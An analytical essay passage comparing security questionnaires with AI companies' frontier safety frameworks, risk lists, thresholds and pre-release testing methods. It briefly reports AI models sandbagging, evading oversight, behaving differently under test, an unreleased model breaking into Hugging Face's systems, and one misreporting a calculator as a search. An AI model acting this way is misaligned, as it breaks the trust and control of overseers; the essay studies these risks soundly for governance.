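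On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for Falcon, its software that protects computers against intrusions and runs deep inside the operating system. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike had sent the file to customers everywhere at once, without trying it on a small group first.

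The 2019 short form had no questions about this kind of failure, but the full form would not have helped much either. The *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2* asks whether the supplier follows a defined process for testing and approving changes, and whether it can return to an earlier working state if a change goes wrong. CrowdStrike could have truthfully answered yes to both. It had a testing process, but a fault in its checking software let the bad file through. It also withdrew the file in under 90 minutes, but by then the affected computers could not start normally, and many had to be repaired by hand.

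CrowdStrike was also a well-examined supplier. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Falcon Platform* (2017) shows that Falcon has been in the registry since 2017. CrowdStrike renewed its published CAIQ answers in May 2026 and its level 2 certificate in July 2025. CrowdStrike's *Compliance and certifications* explains that level 2 requires an independent audit of how it implements the Alliance's controls. An audit can catch a false "yes" on the questionnaire, but an auditor has no particular reason to look for staged releases if none of the controls requires them.

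In August 2025 attackers used Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to reach the data of more than 700 organisations. Customers had connected Drift to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. For each connection, Drift held an access token that let it into the customer's account without a password. The attackers had earlier broken into Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stored source code. They later obtained the tokens and used them to copy customers' data.

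CAIQ-Lite kept the question closest to the first step, which asks whether the supplier has controls to prevent unauthorised access to its source code. Almost any software company would say yes, and the answer would not show whether the controls were good enough. Version 4.0.2 has questions about replacing cryptographic keys regularly and revoking stolen ones, but a supplier could do both and still keep long-lasting access tokens, which are not cryptographic keys.

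Shortening the form removed questions relevant to the first two incidents, but restoring them would probably not have prevented either one. The full form also had gaps, and companies with serious weaknesses could give reassuring answers to its broad yes/no questions. Three well-known incidents are not a representative sample, and smaller breaches might depend more on ordinary measures, such as multifactor login, that CAIQ-Lite no longer covers.

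The incidents also show a problem with deciding who gets the short form. Christiansen recommends it for suppliers with limited access to a company's data. By that measure, a network monitor, a security program and a chat tool might look fairly safe, because none of them has to store much of the buyer's data. But the damage came from their ability to reach or switch off the customer's network, its computers and its accounts with other companies. A buyer can often learn about these risks from its own technical staff before sending the supplier any questions.

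## How AI companies decide which severe risks to track

Companies that build the most capable AI models also work from short lists of risks. A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which such a company names the severe risks it will test its models for, describes the results it would treat as dangerous, and commits to safeguards if a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists other features these policies share, such as conditions for halting development and rules on when to run tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework after a 2024 international summit in Seoul.

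The risk list in an AI company's framework works as a short screen, in place of a full list of every way an AI model could cause severe harm, which nobody has written. The company tests each major model for the listed risks and must act if a model reaches the threshold set for one of them. It may also look at other risks outside the framework, but the framework doesn't require anyone to measure them. Companies choose their lists mostly by judgement because they have no record of catastrophes comparable to the hundreds of past cases that designers of medical rules can use to check their choices.

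OpenAI has explained its choices in more detail than most companies, in three documents that treat the same risks differently.

### OpenAI's first list

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Autonomy covered a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and survive there, and its ability to do AI research. OpenAI graded each category from low to critical. It would not release a model that still rated high in any category after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated critical.

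OpenAI chose "a relatively compact set" of risk categories, partly so that specialists could build tests and safeguards for each one. It also described these categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

A few tripwires can cover many disasters if every disaster depends on at least one of the listed abilities. An AI system that tried to take over a power grid, for example, would probably need to hack into computers, talk people into helping it or work for long periods without supervision. Tests for those abilities could give a warning even if nobody had thought of that plot. But the argument fails for any disaster that depends only on unlisted abilities.

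OpenAI acknowledged that its list of four risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified, and this search helped justify such a short list. OpenAI's Preparedness team would follow new research, watch how people misused models, make the case for adding categories, and report every month to the company's leaders and board.

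### Five tests for a place on the list

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
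- *Severe*: the capability could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: people could not already cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker and for the same cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

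Three areas met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others in a new group called Research Categories and promised to work on threat models and tests for them. These are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging (performing worse in a test than in real use). OpenAI put persuasion in neither group.

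Leaving a risk off OpenAI's tracked list affects publication and outside evaluation as well as testing. OpenAI promises to publish capability results for each tracked category with major releases, and its commitment to use outside evaluators also concerns tracked capabilities. Some research categories carry conditions, but these take effect only after a model reaches the high threshold in a tracked category. Long-range autonomy, for example, then becomes a reason to require a report on safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself.

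Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria also makes assessors more likely to exclude a dangerous one by mistake. Suppose they have a 10% chance of wrongly failing a dangerous risk on each criterion, and their errors are independent. The risk would then pass all five only 59% of the time. In practice, errors probably tend to occur together, so fewer dangerous risks would be excluded. Still, each added criterion can only shorten the list.

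### Why three risks left the list

Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing its criteria but note that it does not explain why the excluded risks don't meet them. OpenAI's comments on persuasion, nuclear weapons and replication do suggest likely reasons.

OpenAI seems to have excluded persuasion because it did not consider the possible harm severe enough. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In 2023, however, OpenAI had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and had called this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

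The change may have come from the new definition, which measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A manipulated election may not directly cause any of these. A risk can therefore fail the severity test because of how OpenAI measures harm, much as a survivor of emergency aortic surgery usually does not count as a case for the HEART score. Persuasion might also fail the fifth test, since influence tends to build up slowly. It more plausibly qualifies as net new. Although propaganda is old, OpenAI's concern in 2023 was that models could make persuasive content at almost no cost, and the 2025 criterion counts a large fall in cost as new.

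Some parts of the old persuasion category stayed in the framework. In 2023, the category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). The 2025 version mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, but both are research categories.

The main obstacle to tracking the risk from nuclear weapons was measuring it. OpenAI argued that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also said that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, make a nuclear attack less plausible. It accepted that the risk was severe and said it would put nuclear research first for that reason. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do. Those tests measure how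 often a model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal.

OpenAI left autonomous replication off its tracked list because it considered the threat models for this risk too immature, which suggests the risk failed the plausible and measurable criteria. Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model that could profitably survive and replicate with minimal human instruction would have rated critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the rating. The 2025 version has no threshold for this ability. OpenAI plans to move replication onto the tracked list in response to further evidence.

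AI self-improvement came from the same earlier category, model autonomy, and stayed on the list. OpenAI described it as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and said it had separate tests for self-improvement. But OpenAI also described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration whose consequences are hard to predict. Replication could fit that description too, so the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement.

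### What happened to the search for unknown risks

In 2023, OpenAI promised a process for finding unknown risks, but the main text of its 2025 framework includes no comparable process. The closest substitutes are a "holistic risk assessment", which draws on internal research and outside experts, and a promise to review the tracked categories periodically or when significant new information appears. Either could lead OpenAI to add a category, but the main text assigns no team to look for unfamiliar risks and sets no schedule for reporting on them. The five research categories are not a way to find unknown risks either, because OpenAI had already identified them.

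In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI is downgrading and excluding key areas of risk, and warns that the official change log is incomplete. The blogger adds that other companies do some of the same things, and defends treating unknown unknowns as a separate category of threat because a company can then allow for dangers it has not yet identified.

A company could reply that nobody can check whether it has looked hard enough for something undefined. The 2023 version partly answered this by requiring a named team and a monthly report, and a board could easily tell whether the report had arrived. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

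### The case for and against requiring a test

Four of the five criteria concern the harm and how it would come about. The other, measurability, depends on how well current tests can measure the risk, so a risk can fail it while being as likely and as deadly as one that passes.

Suppose a company considers two risks from its next model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first would kill 5,000 people and the second would kill 500,000, but researchers have a good test only for the first. The expected number of deaths is 5 from the first risk and 500 from the second. If the company tracks only what it can measure, it leaves out 99% of the expected deaths.

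The procedures that drop rare signs from medical checklists have a similar flaw, because they discard a sign when there is little data on it, regardless of the consequences of missing it. OpenAI's rule is better in one way, since a risk that fails it can become a research category and return to the list once someone develops a test. But OpenAI set no deadline for that work. Thirteen months later, it published a new document that repeated, almost word for word, its explanation of why it could not fully study nuclear risks.

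OpenAI has reasonable arguments for the rule. Tracked categories rely on thresholds, and a company can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold it can't measure. Outsiders couldn't check whether the company had kept its promise either. OpenAI also releases models often and wants tests that keep up, including automated ones it calls scalable evaluations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, presented the changes as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A long list of tracked risks could spread specialists across many weak tests and leave them less time for the biological and cyber tests that already work.

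OpenAI also says it handles the remaining risks in other ways. For persuasion, it cites its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence campaigns, its work on standards for labelling where media come from, and its support for state laws on the subject. It argues that many of these problems need solutions across society, which is fair for political manipulation, since that depends on media, platforms and voters as well as on a model. But none of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model, as the 2023 version did.

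The arguments explain why a risk without a good test needs different treatment, but they don't justify having no binding commitment for it. OpenAI already uses rules that work without exact measurement. It has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. For sandbagging, where test scores may be misleading, one of its planned responses is to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

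Extending that approach to every unmeasured risk would require a company to apply the strictest safeguards to every model, because it could never rule out a risk that has no test. The measurability criterion avoids this burden because a risk triggers nothing by itself until someone has a test for it.

### A second list for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said that its separate Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers four categories: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Manipulation and nuclear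 threats were among the subjects that OpenAI had taken off its tracked list a year earlier.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Listed, but the two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats |
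| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked, with four levels | Left to other policies | Listed, with no tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomous replication | Part of model autonomy | Research category | No separate entry; loss of control has three tiers |
| Unknown risks | Continual search by a named team | Periodic review of the list | General process for identifying risks |

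Not every risk on this list has a threshold. OpenAI uses tiers to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are, but it has none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. The CBRN tiers have a less obvious gap. The second describes a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the third describes new biological threats or fully automated work on biological ones. Neither describes a model that helps someone obtain a nuclear weapon. The short cloud-security questionnaire had a similar weakness, since mobile security still counted as covered with one question left about mobile devices.

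OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes sense for influence campaigns, which often involve many accounts and a real audience that a laboratory test can't reproduce. But monitoring can only find a campaign after it has begun, and it can't justify delaying a release.

OpenAI describes loss of control in more detail. At the second tier, a model performs complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. At the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control. OpenAI says that these tiers, apart from self-improvement, are exploratory too and may change substantially.

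The four categories match those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess these four risks. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide which are systemic, meaning serious and widespread enough to need the full process. A harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse is more likely to qualify, but a harm can qualify without either feature. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 criteria automatically exclude a risk that develops slowly and that people could still remedy.

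The duty to look for other risks is the nearest legal equivalent of OpenAI's old search for unknown unknowns. OpenAI says it identifies systemic risks through "a variety of structured processes", using its own research and advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. It identified the same four categories that the Code already required. Perhaps no other risk was serious enough, but in describing the process OpenAI names none that it considered and rejected, so readers can't judge how widely it looked.

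California's law might give companies a reason to promise less. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that adds a voluntary risk category also adds commitments it could break. But every framework must still address the catastrophic risks that the law defines.

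### How many deaths count as severe

OpenAI's two current documents set different thresholds for severe harm. The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times as high in deaths and 200 times as high in dollars.

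A chemical attack that killed 500 people would therefore count as severe in one document but not in the other. Neither bar depends on how often incidents happen. Five such attacks in ten years would kill 2,500 people, yet none would reach the higher bar by itself. The lower bar also counts deaths from one incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 deaths in 1,000 unconnected conversations would not reach the required 50.

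OpenAI says its high bar lets it give the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This division is sensible if its other policies are strong enough, but it means the framework provides no assurance about an attack that kills hundreds of people.

The lower bar for harm has changed the list of risk categories more than the capability thresholds. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers in the governance framework largely repeat the high and critical thresholds from the Preparedness Framework. An attack that kills 60 people may need less skill than one that kills 6,000, so a lower bar for harm might call for a lower capability threshold. OpenAI does not explain why the same thresholds suit both bars for harm.

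### How other companies' lists differ

OpenAI says a framework from Meta partly inspired its five criteria. Meta's February 2025 framework had four criteria: a risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta did not require the risk to be measurable, so OpenAI seems to have added that test.

Meta's framework left out the measurability test but still covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It gave fuller reasons for covering them, starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to the chains of events that could cause them. One such outcome is an attack in which AI carries out every step of breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score of the twelve companies for this kind of risk modelling, at 41%.

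Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas they looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. In its September update, Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added further thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

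Google DeepMind's decision to give manipulation a threshold weakens the argument that manipulation is too poorly understood for a safety framework, since the company that removed it had access to much the same research. The decision doesn't prove that Google DeepMind can measure the risk well, because a company can set a threshold before it has a good test for it.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It treated cyberattacks as a subject for further investigation, while OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all had cyber thresholds at the time. Version 3, released in February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets.

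Companies with similar products have disagreed about whether to track risks from cyberattacks, manipulation and nuclear weapons. A buyer or regulator who reads only one company's framework could easily mistake its omissions for a settled scientific judgement.

### An outside assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison. They scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

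Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. On identifying risks, the median was 16% and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk.

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on finding unknown risks, and none described a process intended to discover new categories of risk. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new dangers. The chipmaker NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks".

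A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other. Copying would hardly help with unknown risks, because no competitor has a good process for them.

Explanations for leaving risks out were almost as scarce. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, did explain why it left out nuclear and radiological risks, autonomy and self-replication, arguing that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". OpenAI's measurability test follows the same reasoning, and both companies applied it to some of the same risks.

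None of the companies published estimates of how likely and how severe each identified risk was. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a company left out a risk because it was improbable, less harmful or hard to test. The short security questionnaire has the same problem, since its developers never published how much weight they gave to severity.

These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but the researchers could not tell from its framework whether the practice had continued. The scoring also involved judgement, and the standard was deliberately demanding for such a young industry. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. These limits cast little doubt on the result for unknown risks, because judging whether a document describes a process for finding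 them takes less interpretation than judging how good that process is.

The study covered Anthropic's version 2.2, so its scores say nothing about version 3. It also came before OpenAI's governance framework.

### Revisions up to December 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found signs that another model, Astra, might reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI told reporters the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

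Tracking a risk category with a definition, a test and a threshold led OpenAI to act before it released Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and kept many tasks on hold until they met the new standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the critical threshold, the first model to do so.

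The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to fit into a single tracked category. In 2025, OpenAI had warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the company's technical barriers, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Cybersecurity was a tracked category, but long-range autonomy was only a research category.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level. The update seems to have been unfinished when Astra reached that level, and OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. The system card for GPT-6.2 still uses the same three tracked categories.

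The plans announced so far mainly concern safeguards. In August, OpenAI said the revised framework would bring together monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, and would better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out protections for each stage from research to public release. The August announcement does not mention changing the five criteria, returning persuasion or nuclear weapons to the tracked list, or restoring the search for unknown risks.

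## Quick tests that decide whether an AI model is examined further

Once a company has chosen which risks to track, it must decide which models get the expensive tests. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can require specialists and laboratory experiments, and companies release new versions too often to do this for each one. Companies and regulators therefore use cheap tests or criteria, called first-stage tests, to decide whether a model gets a deeper evaluation.

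In a hypothetical example of how these tests work, a company trains a large model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then uses distillation, training a smaller model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens to imitate the large one.

### Counting the computing used in training

The EU and California both first screen AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

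A common estimate of the training operations for a language model, C, multiplies its parameters N by its training tokens D and by six:

C ≈ 6ND

The large model's training compute comes to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The small model's comes to 1.2 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds if regulators count only its own training.

A company can work out how much computing a model's training will use before it begins, and the figure doesn't depend on how well anyone tests the model. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A small model may keep much of a larger one's skill with a fifteenth of the computing. Better data can also produce the same skill with less training, and users can later add to it by giving a model better tools or more time to reason. EU law allows for some of this. The European Commission can designate a model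 below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold poses none.

OpenAI's governance framework follows the legal thresholds, but OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. The small model could fall outside both laws and still need testing under a policy like the Preparedness Framework.

### Updates and smaller copies

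The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It covers minor updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has already judged to be below the high threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

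This saves a lot of work, since a distilled model is usually weaker than its original. But an unexpected increase in capability is hard to notice without testing for it. Suppose the invented company fine-tunes its small model on laboratory protocols for biotechnology customers. The model's general scores barely change, but its advice on growing viruses improves greatly. The general scores alone would give staff no reason to ask for tests, but knowing what was in the training data would.

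Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a more explicit procedure. After further training, the company compares the new version of a model with an earlier one by origin, size, the kinds of data each handles and general benchmark scores. It may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It runs a new full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

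The company compares each update with the last version that had a full assessment, which stops small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a rise of five points on a benchmark counts as material and each update adds three. If the company compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could add 30 points without triggering an assessment. Compared with the last fully assessed version, the second update would trigger one because it is six points ahead.

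Both companies' rules are based on gains in capability. A version that is no more capable but agrees to harmful requests more often could pass under either company's rules. This gap matters less for severe harms beyond the model's ability than for lesser harms.

### Automated tests and deep dives

Every model that OpenAI's framework covers undergoes automated tests called "scalable evaluations" before release. These tests measure proxies, which are easier to measure than the dangerous capability itself. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold.

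The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold and needs safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action. It can also order a "deep dive", which may include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

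Suppose the invented company follows the same procedure. Its large model correctly answers 58% of a set of questions about laboratory problems, below the indicative threshold of 60%, so the panel may stop there. If the score were 63%, the panel might order a study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. If the study showed that the model hardly helps them, the score would have been a false alarm.

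Deep dives can correct false alarms, but they can't catch dangerous models that the automated tests fail to flag. If the tests flag 90% of models with a dangerous capability and deep dives confirm 95% of those, the whole process catches 85.5%. Improving the deep dives alone can't raise that figure above 90%.

OpenAI has two partial remedies. The panel can order a deep dive regardless of the scores, and the company promises periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but doesn't say how often. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

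### What high and low scores show

A high score on a proxy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little help to someone doing the work. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish it. These tests resemble the PERC rule for blood clots in the lung, where a positive result means only that the doctor has to investigate further.

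A low score can rule out a capability only if the testers drew out what the model can do. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions correctly but refuses 70% of them. It scores 24%, but a criminal who got around the refusals would have a model that can answer 80%. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, on the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. A low score is even weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, since it may behave differently in real use.

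### When OpenAI could not rule out danger

In August 2026 OpenAI treated doubt about a model as a positive result. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests of Astra and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capability. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the high threshold.

A model meets the critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either.

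OpenAI nevertheless tightened security and paused some work, as described earlier. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, though other work on the model could continue.

If OpenAI had waited for proof, work on a model that might have critical capability could have continued under weaker controls. Acting on doubt causes delay whenever the doubt proves unfounded. It also depends on a test that can raise the doubt. OpenAI acted on strong results, and a low score from a poor test would probably not have caused concern.

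### Google DeepMind's lower thresholds

Another way to catch more models is to add a second threshold at a lower level of harm. Google DeepMind did this in April 2026 with its Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its existing Critical Capability Levels. In the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026), Flynn, King and Dragan say the new levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner.

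| Threshold | What reaching it means | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | The model could cause significant but not severe harm | Applies safeguards in proportion and assesses the remaining risk |
| Alert threshold | The model may soon reach a critical level | Analyses the risk more closely and prepares a response |
| Critical Capability Level | The model could cause severe harm without safeguards | Applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and writes a detailed case that it is acceptable |

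There are two Tracked Capability Levels so far. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a significant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It reaches the second if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. A model can therefore reach the second level even if Google DeepMind is unsure whether it would undermine human control.

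Cyberattacks and manipulation have no Tracked Capability Level, so a model that could cause significant but not severe harm in those areas triggers no action at this stage. If a model is below every level, the company considers its risk acceptable.

A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes the new levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but finds both definitions vague. The framework does not explain where significant harm becomes severe, and it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level for stealth. Until the company clarifies this, two assessors could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached a level.

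### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Lower thresholds don't help if a dangerous behaviour is too rare to appear during testing. By the rule of three, a test with no failures in 10,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower because test questions are often harder, but the test can't confirm this.

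In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI tried to make its tests more like real use. Researchers took past conversations with ChatGPT, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They studied about 1.3 million conversations and estimated how often new models would misbehave in 20 specific ways. Their estimates typically differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around tenfold. The method would also have revealed an unexpected fault before release, in which one model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

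The researchers could not expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. They also warn that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in the run is about 10%, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100. To find these rare failures, OpenAI still relies on experts who deliberately try to provoke them.

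### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that the highest probability among the questions tends to rise in a fairly regular way as the number of questions grows.

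They first convert each question's probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least that high:

ln(share) = aψ + b

Forecasting the riskiest of n questions involves setting the share to 1/n, reading the score off the line and converting it back into a probability.

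In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest question has a 1 in 1,000 (10^−3) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 100,000 (10^−5) chance. On a line through these two points, the exponent shrinks in size by 40% with each tenfold increase in the number of questions.

| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
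| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 63 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 12 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no harmful answers. But the forecast suggests that wider use would include questions that produce harmful answers quite often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

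To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, although it could give the same help in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would produce such an answer more than half the time.

The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far short of the billions that popular models receive. They also rely on future questions resembling the tested ones, but attackers adapt their questions to the model. Testers have to choose which behaviour to look for in advance, so the method can't reveal a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

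### Cheaper estimates of rare answers

Later work has made it cheaper to measure the probability for each question, which otherwise means asking the question thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They collect answers from this unsafe version and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. For k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimated probability is

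(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of giving that answer and q is the unsafe version's.

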